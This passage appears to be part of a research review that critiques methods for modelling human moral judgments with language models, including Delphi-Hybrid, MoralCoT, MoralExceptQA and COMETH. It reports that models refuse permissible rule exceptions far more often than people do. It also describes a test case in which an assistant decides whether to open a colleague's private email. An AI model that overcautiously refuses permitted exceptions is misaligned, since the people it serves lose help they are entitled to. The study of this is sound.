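
| Judgment | Verdict | Weight | Clashes with the original event's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: shooting a bear to save your child | Negative | 3 | n/a |
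| Paraphrase: defending your child by shooting a bear | Neutral | 3 | Yes |
| Paraphrase: shooting a bear that threatens your child | Neutral | 3 | Yes |
| Part: shooting a bear | Negative | 1 | No |
| Part: save your child | Positive | 1 | No |
| Do not kill, version 1 | Neutral | 1 | Yes |
| Do not kill, version 2 | Neutral | 1 | Yes |

The weights add up to 13. If the solver keeps everything, it violates all four constraints and scores 13. If it drops Delphi's verdict on the original event, it loses 3 points but satisfies all four constraints, for a total of 10 + 4 = 14. No other choice does better. Dropping both versions of the rule, for example, gives 11 + 2 = 13.

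Of the six remaining judgments, four are neutral, one is negative and one is positive. The system's verdict is neutral, although Delphi's own verdict was negative. The published illustration of this event shows the same change from negative to neutral.

In this example, the optimization does not change the outcome, since a simple vote among all seven judgments would also favor neutral, by four to two to one. Two of the four votes for neutral come from the two versions of the rule against killing, so one principle counts twice, much as Kaleido's sum counted honesty and the duty to tell the truth separately.

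### A gain on hard questions and a loss on ordinary ones

For the harder test, Jiang and colleagues chose questions from Delphi's online demo on morally charged topics that were difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each event, and the majority verdict became the correct answer. That answer may rest on a three-to-two vote, so some "errors" match what a large minority of people think. The score treats neutral and positive verdicts as the same, so changing a verdict from negative to neutral can change whether it counts as correct.

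Jiang and colleagues describe the 3.7-point gain on these hard questions as relatively sizeable and the 2.0-point loss on the Norm Bank sample as minimal, but the gain is less than twice the loss. On a mixture of the two sets, Delphi-Hybrid would give more correct answers than Delphi only if more than about 35% of the questions resembled the hard ones. Jiang's later research statement, *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment*, reports the gain but not the loss.

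### Why the effect changes direction

Delphi-Hybrid's steps suit cases such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which Delphi got wrong. Splitting the sentence at "if" separates the act from the pleasant phrase about jobs, and the rule against killing also applies to the act. Creating jobs could not justify genocide, so the act can safely be judged without that phrase.

In many ordinary cases, though, the second part changes the moral character of the first. "Skipping work when you are sick" splits into "skipping work", which sounds irresponsible, and "you are sick", which isn't an action at all. Adding up verdicts on the two parts leaves out the fact that illness excuses the absence. Delphi is fairly good at using this information when given the full sentence. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context, and whenever they added context to a simple action,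 Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's.

Delphi also has an advantage on the original Norm Bank wording, because it trained on many thousands of questions written in the same style. Fragments and GPT-3's paraphrases are less like its training data. A paraphrase can also pass the filters but slightly change the case.

Some of the reversal may simply reflect how many mistakes Delphi makes on each test. Delphi-Hybrid can gain only by correcting Delphi's wrong verdicts, and lose only by spoiling its right ones. The change in accuracy is

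f(1 − a) − ba

where a is Delphi's accuracy, f is the share of wrong verdicts that the added steps correct, and b is the share of right verdicts that they spoil. Suppose they correct 25% of the wrong verdicts and spoil 4% of the right ones. Delphi's two-way accuracy on the Norm Bank's free-form questions is about 93%, so there the steps would lower accuracy by about 2.0 points. On a harder test where Delphi scored 75%, the same rates would raise accuracy by about 3.3 points.

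All of these figures except the 93% are invented, but they show that the effect can change direction even if decomposition works equally well on both sets, because the harder set would contain more mistakes to correct. To find out whether parts and rules are especially good at correcting mistakes in morally charged cases, researchers would need to compare the two rates on each test set.

A system could try to keep the gain and avoid the loss by using the extra steps only when they are likely to help. Jiang and colleagues describe the symbolic mechanism as optional in their code release. For example, Delphi could answer alone when its verdicts on several wordings of a situation agree, and the full system could handle the rest. This would miss situations where Delphi gives the same wrong verdict for every wording.

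### How much could paraphrasing explain?

Paraphrasing gives Delphi several attempts at the same question, which adds computation but no moral structure. If Delphi's mistake depends on how the question happens to be worded, a vote among the answers to the paraphrases can correct it without breaking the question into parts or applying rules.

The published graph for "mass genocide for greater good" suggests that this matters. Delphi judged the original wording neutral but both paraphrases negative, including "mass genocide in the name of the greater good". A simple vote would have given the right answer, whether among the three wordings or among all eleven judgments in the graph, nine of which are negative. A vote among the wordings would also have been enough in the worked example above, where two of the three are neutral.

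The way Jiang and colleagues chose the hard questions also favors paraphrasing. Questions that are difficult for Delphi will tend to include some that it gets wrong only because of their exact wording, so paraphrasing should help more on this set than on a random sample.

Their article compares Delphi only with the complete system, so the 3.7-point gain does not show how much each step contributes. An ablation, which tests the system with components removed, could separate these contributions. One version would vote only among paraphrases, with as many Delphi calls as the full system uses. Others would add the parts, then the rules, then the solver. Jiang and colleagues released most of what this requires, including the code that combines the judgments and the scripts that prepare the test data.

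### Does a solver add anything to a vote?

Evidence from outside morality suggests that it can. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 and a MAX-SAT solver to answer true-or-false questions about common sense. GPT-3 generates reasons why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then does the same for those reasons. The solver then finds the most consistent set of answers.

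This method scored 72.5% on one set of questions, but only 61.3% without the second layer of reasons. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several sampled answers, scored 61.4%. Self-consistency used 20 samples per question, while this method generated at most 18 explanations, although it needed further calls to check them, so its advantage did not come simply from producing more text.

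Much of the 11-point lead over self-consistency depended on a second, small model trained to recognize whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. When Jung and colleagues used GPT-3's own probabilities instead, accuracy fell to 65.6%, which reduced the lead to about 4 points.

Moral judgments may benefit less from this approach. "Captain Kirk belongs to *Star Wars*" and "Captain Kirk doesn't belong to *Star Wars*" can't both be true, so finding the contradiction helps locate the error. But "shooting a bear is wrong" and "shooting a bear to save your child is okay" can both be correct. A solver would reject a sound judgment if it treated them as contradictory, but it couldn't determine which one should decide the case if it left them unlinked.

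A solver also adds nothing if the constraints do not connect different judgments. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) applies MAX-SAT to 600 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 identifies whether each comment attributes harm, intent, empathy or an apology to the person asking. It also rates the comment's reasoning, and this rating determines the comment's weight. The solver decides each of the four points, and a decision tree turns them into a verdict.

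No constraint in that solver links harm to intent, or either of them to empathy, so it decides each point by a weighted vote. The pipeline's moral structure lies in the four questions and the decision tree. Munir and colleagues say that one expert with a weight of 50 would prevail over ten poor comments with a weight of 5 each, but both sides total 50. The system's verdicts differed from Reddit's in 62% of the disputes, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time. Neither figure compares the pipeline with a direct verdict from GPT-5.1.

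Delphi-Hybrid's constraints connect different judgments, so its solver can produce a result that a vote would not. The ablation can show whether this happens often enough to affect accuracy.

### Tuned weights and the alternative of more labels

Jiang and colleagues chose the weights of 3, 1 and 1 because they worked well on development data, which researchers use to adjust a system before the final test. They also used events from this data to pick the words that signal moral concepts. A hand-built word list can be fitted more closely to the quirks of a dataset than three round numbers, which leave little room for this. The development data therefore gave Delphi-Hybrid some help that Delphi did not have, in addition to the help from GPT-3 and COMET.

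Developers could also use labeled examples to repair Delphi directly, as Jiang and colleagues did with Delphi+. They selected 78,131 questions from the online demo, most of them about gender, race or other social identities, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. The additional training data also covered trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good", the same type of case that Delphi-Hybrid's rules address.

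Delphi+ received extra training but still predicts verdicts directly. When Jiang and colleagues tested whether the models affirmed human rights for 213 social groups, the extra training lowered the error rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. They compared Delphi-Hybrid with the original Delphi but not with Delphi+, so it remains unclear whether rules or more labels would correct more of the hard cases. A fair test would need new questions, because the training data for Delphi+ and the hard questions for Delphi-Hybrid both came from the demo.

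## MoralCoT: answering subquestions before the verdict

MoralCoT, a prompting method from 2022, uses the language model itself to combine judgments about a case, whereas Delphi-Hybrid uses a solver. The model first answers a series of questions about the case, such as who would be worse off, and then gives a verdict. The answers are ordinary text, so there are no scores and no formula to combine them.

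*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) compared MoralCoT with asking the same model for a verdict directly. The subquestions raised F1, a measure of agreement with people, from 53.94 to 64.47. The number of wrong verdicts hardly changed, though, because most of the gain came from the model answering "no" less often.

### Three rules and 148 possible exceptions

The MoralExceptQA test consists of 148 short stories in which someone might break a rule. The model has to predict whether people would allow it.

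| Rule | Vignettes | Exceptions people allowed | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | 66 | 33 | The reason for cutting, the delay to others, whether the person has already waited |
| No interfering with someone else's property | 54 | 11 | The damage and the reward for doing it |
| No cannonballing into the pool | 28 | 14 | The reason for the rule and the situation that day |

The labels come from psychology studies with hundreds of participants in the United States. In the line study, 88% of participants would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order first, but only 5% would let a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours skip ahead. In the property study, a stranger asks a man named Hank to do something to his neighbor's property, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The stranger offers between $100 and $1 million, or threatens to kill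 Hank's son.

Jin and colleagues invented the cannonball rule so that nobody would know its exceptions in advance. A summer camp bans cannonballing either because splashes ruin the children's art or because the noise distracts the art class. Each version of the rule comes with the same 14 situations. If the children in the art tent are wearing headphones, a cannonball does no harm when the reason for the ban is noise, but it still ruins the art when the reason is splashing. A model that only recognizes familiar phrases should struggle, because the right answer depends on what the rule is for.

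### The chain of questions

MoralCoT draws on contractualism, the view that an act is permissible if the people it affects would agree to it. Jin and colleagues describe three steps that people go through when they consider an exception. They think about what the rule is for, whether breaking it is compatible with that purpose, and what else is at stake. The prompt asks six questions, paraphrased here:

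1. Does the action violate a rule?
2. What is the reason for the rule?
3. Whom does the action affect?
4. Who will be worse off, and by how much?
5. Who will be better off, and by how much?
6. Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?

The model then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the action was OK. At each step it receives the vignette and everything so far:

cᵢ = (t, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ)

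Here t is the vignette, q is a question, and a is the model's answer. A mistake in an early answer stays in the prompt for all later answers.

The list omits part of the theory behind it, because Question 2 asks why the rule exists but no question asks whether this particular action would defeat that purpose. Unless the model makes that connection unprompted, it weighs only costs and benefits. Question 6 also comes close to asking for the verdict itself. The model does most of its weighing when it answers that question, and a user who disagrees cannot adjust the weights as they could in Kaleido.

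### A higher F1 with almost as many errors

The base model was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Neither method used labeled examples. The table also includes Delphi++, a version of Delphi trained on 200,000 additional situations from its public demo.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy (%) | Errors that are a wrong "no" (%) | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
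| Always "no" | 45.99 | 60.81 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Delphi++ | 58.27 | 62.16 | 76.79 | 0.34 | 1.34 |
| InstructGPT asked directly | 53.94 | 64.36 | 98.52 | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| MoralCoT | 64.47 | 66.05 | 66.96 | 0.38 | 3.20 |

Jin and colleagues emphasize MoralCoT's 6.2-point lead over Delphi++, but the two systems use different base models. The 10.5-point lead over InstructGPT is better evidence of the subquestions' effect.

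F1 rewards a system for finding the cases with a given label without assigning that label to too many others. For the label "yes", it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of wrong ones, and FN the number of times the system wrongly said "no". Jin and colleagues calculate F1 for "yes" and for "no", then average the two according to how common each label is. People allowed 58 of the 148 exceptions. A system that always says "no" is right about the other 90, so its accuracy is 61%. Its F1 is 76 for "no" but 0 for "yes", which gives a weighted average of only 46.

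The published accuracy and error shares are enough to estimate how many answers of each type the model gave.

| | InstructGPT asked directly | MoralCoT |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 7 | 41 |
| Correct "yes" | 6 | 24 |
| Wrong "yes" | 1 | 17 |
| Wrong "no" | 52 | 34 |
| All errors | 53 | 50 |

(The figures are rounded averages over four wordings of the prompt, so they do not always add up.)

Asked directly, InstructGPT refused almost every exception. With the subquestions, it allowed about 34 more, of which 18 were right and 16 wrong, a net improvement of two or three verdicts out of 148. Correcting two or three wrong "no" answers alone would have raised F1 by about 3 points. The other 7 or so points of the gain came from replacing wrong "no" answers with wrong "yes" answers, which raises F1 when a system says "yes" too rarely.

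Still, the extra exceptions matched people's judgments more often than random changes would have. People allowed about 37% of the cases that InstructGPT refused when asked directly, so changing 34 of those answers at random would have produced about 13 correct exceptions instead of 18. Accuracy would have fallen to 58%, and F1 would have risen by only about 2 points. The subquestions, or something else about the longer prompt, helped the model identify cases where people would allow an exception.

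A simple control could show whether InstructGPT already had that information. The direct method allows an exception when "yes" is more likely than "no". Jin and colleagues recorded both probabilities, so they could lower this threshold until the direct method also allowed 41 exceptions. If the direct method's F1 then matched MoralCoT's, the subquestions would have improved F1 no more than adjusting the threshold does.

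The wording of the final question may also have contributed. Three of the four direct prompts ask whether it is OK or acceptable "to break the rule", which invites a "no". Only one of the four MoralCoT prompts ends that way, and the others ask whether the action was OK or acceptable. Results also varied with the wording, with a reported spread of about 5 F1 points for each method. MoralCoT's accuracy gain of 1.7 points is smaller than the spread in its accuracy.

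### Worse probabilities

The last two columns of the results table compare the model's probability of "yes" with the share of people who said "yes". Mean absolute error, the average gap between the two, stayed at 0.38, so MoralCoT was no better at predicting how divided people were.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. For one vignette it is

−h ln q − (1 − h) ln(1 − q)

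where h is the share of people who allow the exception and q is the model's probability of "yes". Suppose 60% of people allow it. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% scores 0.98, while one that gives it 99.9% scores 2.76, although both return the majority's verdict. Lower is better, and giving 50% to every vignette would score 0.69.

MoralCoT's score of 3.20 is twice as bad as the direct method's and far worse than always predicting 50%. This is likely because the model has just written whether the benefits outweigh the costs, so "yes" or "no" follows almost automatically. MoralCoT's final probability would therefore be a poor guide to how controversial a case is, whereas Kaleido's entropy gave some indication of this.

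### Can wrong considerations improve a verdict?

Jin and colleagues also tested whether InstructGPT understood the considerations behind its verdicts. They asked it multiple-choice questions that people had answered in the original studies. The questions covered the loss to others, the benefit to the rule-breaker, and whether the action was compatible with the rule's purpose. The table gives F1 scores for the line and cannonball vignettes.

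| Question about | InstructGPT | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to others | 55.04 | 35.23 |
| Benefit to the rule-breaker | 44.17 | 27.48 |
| The rule's purpose | 36.56 | 41.50 |

The purpose score is below chance because of one group of vignettes, in which children line up for a snack. When asked whether the child had already waited the appropriate amount of time, a question with three possible answers, InstructGPT agreed with people only 7% of the time. It agreed 83% of the time on the deli, bathroom and airport lines, where the question was simply whether the person had already waited once. A score as low as 7% suggests consistent misreading rather than guessing. The question also fits some of the snack vignettes badly, such as the one about a girl who already has her snack and is only bringing more napkins.

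MoralCoT helped most on the line cases, most of which are snack vignettes, although the model often seemed to misjudge the purpose of the rule against cutting in line. F1 rose from 42.40 to 62.10 on the line cases, compared with 50.48 to 54.04 on cannonballing and 70.00 to 70.68 on property.

This does not prove that wrong considerations led to right verdicts, because the multiple-choice questions were not part of the chain. MoralCoT asks why people wait in line, and a model could answer that well while misjudging how long a particular child has waited. The model's answers about losses and benefits were also better than chance, and may have been enough for it to reach the right verdicts.

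The questions may also help by making the model include facts it would otherwise leave out. When Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT to explain its direct verdicts, 79% of the explanations quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. For example, the model answered that a cannonball was not allowed on a rainy day when the art was already wet and ruined, on the grounds that the child was "still breaking the rule". Asking who will be better off brings up the case for an exception, and may make "yes" more likely even if the model answers that question inaccurately.

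Accurate dollar estimates should matter more when the verdict depends on a close comparison, as in the property cases. People said on average that Hank would want $800 to let someone paint his mailbox blue, while InstructGPT's estimate was $1. For breaking all his windows, people's estimate was $47,200 and InstructGPT's was $1 million. These errors may help explain why MoralCoT did no better on the property cases than always answering "no", which scores 70.60.

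Researchers could test whether the content of the subquestion answers matters by replacing the model's answers and asking for the verdict again. The replacements could be people's answers or answers copied from an unrelated vignette. If the copied answers produced the same gain, the considerations would not be responsible for it.

### Training a model to write the moral steps

Prompting can only use what a model has already learned. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, instead trained models to write intermediate moral steps before the verdict. They used the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions and chatbot replies in which annotators had recorded whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral about each reply, and which moral foundations were involved. Moral foundations are six broad concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty,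 authority and sanctity.

DeepSeek, a large Chinese model, wrote the steps for the training examples. In the published prompts, it defines the relevant foundations, states what the reply implies, and explains how that upholds or violates them. For example, one reply to a question about why some people's stomachs are soft says that "some people are built that way". On its own, this could be an insult or an excuse. In the middle step, DeepSeek connects the reply to the question and concludes that bodies naturally vary. DeepSeek received the correct judgment before writing each explanation, so the steps always led to the right answer.

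Liu and colleagues then trained three small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on up to 23,500 examples. For comparison, they trained other copies on the labels alone, or on generic step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek wrote for the same examples. The table averages accuracy over the three models and three training set sizes.

| What the model trained on | Finding the moral foundations (%) | Judging the reply (%) |
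|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 46 | 31 |
| Labels, with definitions or correct foundations supplied | 56 | 32 |
| Labels with generic reasoning | 54 | 64 |
| Labels with moral steps | 74 | 72 |

The moral steps beat direct training by about 40 points at judging replies, but the directly trained models are not a credible baseline. One of them scored 15%, while always giving the most common of the three answers would score at least 33%. Something must have gone wrong in training or in extracting the answers. Delphi, which was also trained directly, reached 80% with three labels, though on different questions and with far more examples.

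Generic reasoning is a better comparison because those models also learned to write text before the answer, and DeepSeek also saw the correct label when writing that text. The moral steps lead generic reasoning by 8 points. Some of that lead could come from extra labels, since the models in the table learned to predict the moral foundations as well as the judgment. An earlier version of the paper reported only 64% to 68% for moral steps on the two smaller models, about the same as generic reasoning in the later version. The direct baselines are identical in both versions, so the advantage seems to depend on details of the moral steps or how the models learned them.

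The result on identifying moral foundations is stronger evidence that moral structure helps. Direct training worked reasonably well on this task, and generic reasoning did no better than supplying definitions, but the moral steps still added 18 points. However, a system can identify a moral consideration without being able to weigh it correctly against others.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the one that MoralCoT lacks. They let a trained model write its steps, then replaced the foundations it had named with the correct ones just before the verdict, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose consistently, so the verdict in these models depends partly on which considerations appear in the text. It is unclear which steps matter, because they did not remove steps individually, or how stable the gains are, because they reported the best of three training runs.

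### Labels or reasons?

Training on people's own reasons gives less consistent results. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, wrote ten scenarios in which someone might depart from a policy, each with six levels of severity. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake but has said not to pay more than $10. When the flour costs $10.01, 92% of people buy it. They collected decisions and explanations from 303 people, then measured how far each model's refusal rate was from the participants' rate.

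| Training | GPT-4o: average gap (points) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes/no decisions | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, which fits their results for GPT-4o but not for Gemini. The Gemini comparison is also better controlled, because both versions trained on all 303 responses to all ten scenarios. OpenAI's system rejected many of the GPT-4o training files, so the two GPT-4o versions trained on different numbers of responses and partly different scenarios.

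The training examples also put "yes" or "no" before the explanation. GPT-4o therefore learned to give its verdict before writing any reasons, so the written reasons could not guide the verdict and the model remained a direct predictor. The explanations may still have taught it more about each case than one-word answers could.

DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to say "no" less often, which the MoralExceptQA experiment did not do. They shuffled the severity levels and compared each model's refusals with people's refusals at the wrong levels. The match was closer with the levels in their true order, so the models had learned something about which exceptions people allow. The models also applied this to new scenarios. After learning from explanations in one scenario, Gemini had an average gap of 15.8 points on the others, and GPT-4o had one of 23.6.

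### What happens with newer models?

No one appears to have published a rerun of MoralExceptQA on models from 2025 or 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still cites the 2022 result. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that Kwon and colleagues reached an F1 of 84.34 in 2023 by combining GPT-4 with features from moral psychology. That is 20 points above MoralCoT, but the stronger base model could account for much of the difference.

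Related tests suggest that models released after InstructGPT still tend to refuse exceptions. DiSorbo and colleagues tested 13 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and all four model families refused far more often than people did. They also had GPT-4o-mini write moral reasoning steps that applied the policy, considered an exception and reached a tentative conclusion. This narrowed the model's average gap with people only slightly, from 45.3 to 40.6 points.

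Telling models to use a particular ethical theory did not help much either. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason as a consequentialist, its answer was still not to buy the flour for one cent too much, because the friend might be upset. That answer gave the friend's possible reaction more weight than most people would. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, had more success with prompts built on value systems and ethical theories. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), that structure improved accuracy and coherence across twelve open models. So the benefit of moral prompts varies with the task, and a test of exceptions may be an especially hard one.

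The closest successor to MoralCoT gives the most favorable result. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) developed new prompts on 130 variants of the story about Hank and his neighbor, then tested them on 240 cases involving AI agents. In one case, an AI assistant could save a project by opening an absent colleague's private email archive. A "virtual bargaining" prompt tells the model to list the people affected and the possible actions, and to simulate what everyone would agree to. The models were o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

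Virtual bargaining was almost perfectly accurate. Asking for only "yes" or "no" did reasonably well overall but clearly worse on the hard cases, where the correct answer was always to break the rule. Asking the model to find and apply simple rules did badly on those cases. In the email example, DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive under both of these prompts but agreed after simulating a bargain.

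Levine and colleagues set the correct answers according to what would benefit everyone involved, not by surveying people. The bargaining prompt includes an instruction to treat the outcome of such a bargain as the moral answer so, unlike the bare question, it gives the model the standard used to grade it. The bargaining prompt also used the most tokens of the four prompts tested. The experiment shows that these models can accurately carry out a moral procedure specified for them, but it does not show whether the procedure predicts what people would say.

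MoralExceptQA's labels come from people, and the dataset is public, so rerunning the test on current models would be easy. The rerun should include the direct method with an adjusted threshold, and some new vignettes, because models released since 2022 may have been trained on the originals.

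## Pipelines that learn their weights from human judgments

MoralCoT has the language model weigh the moral considerations. Two later systems use a language model only to read a case and fill in a list of features, such as how much damage an action does. A small formula, fitted to people's judgments, then turns the features into a verdict.

The first system uses GPT-4 to read the MoralExceptQA vignettes about breaking rules. Its verdicts matched people's no more often than GPT-4's direct answers did, but it estimated the share of people who would allow each exception much more accurately. The second, COMETH, agreed with people about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the same models were prompted directly. This is weaker evidence for the pipeline than the gap suggests, because only the pipeline received human labels and many of the direct answers were unusable.

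### Three ways to give GPT-4 a formula

*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) presents three versions of a system, each relying more on existing psychology than the one before.

In the first version, GPT-4 reads all the vignettes about one rule and lists the information that matters most for judging them. For the stories about Hank and his neighbor's property, one item was whether there is a threat to Hank's son. GPT-4 then goes through the vignettes one at a time, each in a separate chat, and gives every item a value. A linear regression uses these values to predict the share of people who would allow the action:

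p = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a feature's value and each b is the weight that best fits people's judgments.

The second version takes its features from psychologists' studies instead. The four main features for the ban on cannonballing are whether the children in the art tent will be distracted, whether the art will be ruined, how much the jump helps someone else, and how much the child needs to do it. GPT-4 answers on the scale the original participants used. The distraction scale runs from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", which the regression treats as 1 to 4.

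The third version also replaces the regression with the psychologists' own model of the judgment, where one exists. For Hank's case it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β·comp)))

where "offer" is the stranger's payment and "comp" is the cost of reversing the damage. β is the number of dollars it takes to offset one dollar of damage, and γ controls how sharply opinion shifts around that point. If β were 2 and the repair cost $500, half of people would accept the act at an offer of $1,000. The formula has no separate term for the threat to Hank's son, which GPT-4 listed without help from psychologists.

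For cutting in line, Kwon and colleagues used a network that represents how people's preferences change with context. They had no such model for cannonballing, so they kept the regression.

### No more correct verdicts than GPT-4 alone

| Method | F1 | Accuracy (%) | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.47 | 66.05 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4 asked directly | 83.18 | 84.29 | 0.29 | 3.92 |
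| GPT-4 with automatic chain of thought | 77.09 | 79.57 | 0.33 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.01 | 72.13 | 0.37 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4's own features, regression | 83.58 | 83.33 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Psychologists' features, regression | 84.34 | 84.13 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Psychologists' features and models | 84.34 | 84.13 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Psychologists' models, people's feature ratings | 88.27 | 88.10 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

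The abstract of an earlier workshop version, also titled *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, reports a gain of 20 F1 points over the previous best result, MoralCoT on InstructGPT. Almost 19 of those points come from asking GPT-4 directly.

The pipelines may not have been tested on the same questions as GPT-4 was when asked for verdicts directly. Their accuracies equal 105 and 106 correct out of 126, and no whole number of correct answers out of 148 would produce them. GPT-4's direct score, however, fits 148 vignettes with four wordings each. Some vignettes therefore seem to be missing from the pipelines' results, so a one-point difference in either direction means little.

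The table also shows that MoralCoT's benefit did not carry over to GPT-4, a stronger model. Its subquestions raised InstructGPT's F1 by 10.5 points but lowered GPT-4's by 16. Automatic chain of thought, a general method with no built-in moral questions, lowered GPT-4's F1 by 6 points.

The pipelines' main advantage is in predicting how divided people are. GPT-4's direct answers missed the share of people who said "yes" by 29 points on average, slightly worse than the 26 points Jin and colleagues reported for always answering "no". The regressions missed by 10 points.

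Much of this improvement could come from fitting to human judgments rather than from the moral features. If 75% of people allow an exception and GPT-4 gives "yes" a probability of 99%, the verdict is right but the probability is off by 24 points. A regression trained on the percentages learns to avoid such extremes. A simple correction to GPT-4's direct answers might do the same without any moral features. It would replace each "yes" with the average share of people who allowed the exceptions where GPT-4 answered "yes", and each "no" with the average share where it answered "no". This calibration step would be similar to Kaleido's.

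Kwon and colleagues don't mention holding out any vignettes, so the regressions were apparently tested on the same cases that were used to set their weights. The cannonball study has only 28 vignettes for four main features, so a regression could partly fit patterns specific to those vignettes. The error was 0.10 on these vignettes but could be higher on new ones.

### When accurate features make the prediction worse

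Accuracy rose by 4 points when people rather than GPT-4 supplied the feature ratings, even though GPT-4's estimates of the cost of reversing the damage to Hank's neighbor were closer to the true costs than people's, which were often too high. The formula comes from studies of human judgment, so it works best with the estimates people actually make, including the mistaken ones.

Anyone designing such a pipeline therefore has to choose between predicting the verdicts people give and predicting the verdicts they would give if they knew the facts. For the first goal, the features should reproduce people's errors. For the second, GPT-4's estimates would be preferable, even though they lower the measured accuracy.

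Kwon and colleagues' second experiment gives a better case for the formula. People in a fishing community are deciding whether to switch to a more powerful hook. One person's switch does hardly any harm, but if too many switch, the fish die out. Psychologists have found that people judge such acts partly by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, and they model the judgment as

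P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is how well things go if nobody switches, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people do. τ and β are constants. The larger the loss from everyone switching, the less acceptable the act.

When GPT-4 estimated the consequences and the formula produced the verdict, every verdict was correct and the average error was 0.13. When asked for the verdicts directly, GPT-4 got half of them right, with an error of 0.44.

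The direct answers had a correlation of 0.66 with the correct values, against 0.92 for the pipeline, so they varied in roughly the right way, although Kwon and colleagues describe them as completely unresponsive to the relevant features. GPT-4 may have favored one answer so strongly that its probabilities rarely crossed 50%. The pipeline's questions also told GPT-4 to work out what would happen if everyone used the hook. Adding the same instruction to the direct prompt would show how much of the gain came from the formula.

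### How COMETH sorts cases into contexts

In *Morality Is Contextual*, Morlat, Chartouny and colleagues (2025) use human judgments to group cases before fitting any weights. They wrote 300 scenarios based on the ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and illegal protest. The 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, each judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", which gave about 17 judgments per scenario.

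A language model first reduces every scenario to its main action, following prompts to ignore targets, motives, consequences and places. In the paper's example, a doctor performs euthanasia on a terminally ill adult, and Llama 8B shortens this to "Performs euthanasia" under two of the five prompts. The system can then group the scenario with others about euthanasia. A later step has to add back details such as whether the patient consented.

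This reduction was unnecessary for these scenarios. Morlat and colleagues grouped the full texts by similarity and recovered the six actions with a score of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. The best score with a language model was 0.90. They caution that their scenarios have a uniform style and that more varied texts might need the reduction.

Within each action, COMETH then groups scenarios that people judged alike. It compares the split of judgments on a new scenario, P, with the split in each existing group, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

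D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is 0 when the splits are identical and grows as they differ more. If 70% of people blame the agent, 20% are neutral and 10% support the act, D is about 0.02 when the scenario is compared with a group at 60%, 25% and 15%. It is about 0.37 when the scenario is compared with a group at 30%, 30% and 40%. COMETH adds the scenario to the closest group if D is below 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one. It also merges groups that become too similar. Morlat and colleagues call the resulting groups moral contexts, and each action ended up with four to six of them.

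Some of these contexts may have arisen by chance. Morlat and colleagues chose the threshold using simulated scenarios with 1,000 judgments each, while the real scenarios have about 17 each. With so few judgments, roughly one in eight scenarios that belong to an existing group would miss the threshold by chance.

The language model next receives the groups and writes five short features for each. The features must describe the situation without evaluating it. For stealing, this produced 25 features, including "urgent need", "food for family" and "login credentials". The model then marks each feature as present or absent in each scenario.

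These marks can be unreliable. For "A father steals food to feed his starving children", the model marked "urgent need" and "food for family", but it also marked "from neighbors", "from warehouses", "fruit from stall" and "snacks from cafeteria", which the sentence doesn't mention.

Finally, COMETH scores how well a scenario's features fit each context. For features that are either present or absent, a weighted score of this type has the form

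score = Σ wₖ [xₖ ln fₖ + (1 − xₖ) ln(1 − fₖ)]

where xₖ is 1 if the scenario has feature k and 0 if not, fₖ is how common the feature is in that context, and wₖ is a weight fitted to the data. If "urgent need" occurs in 80% of one context and 20% of another, a scenario with that feature fits the first better, and a larger weight makes the difference count for more. COMETH picks the best-fitting context and returns its most common judgment.

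### Where the 30% comes from

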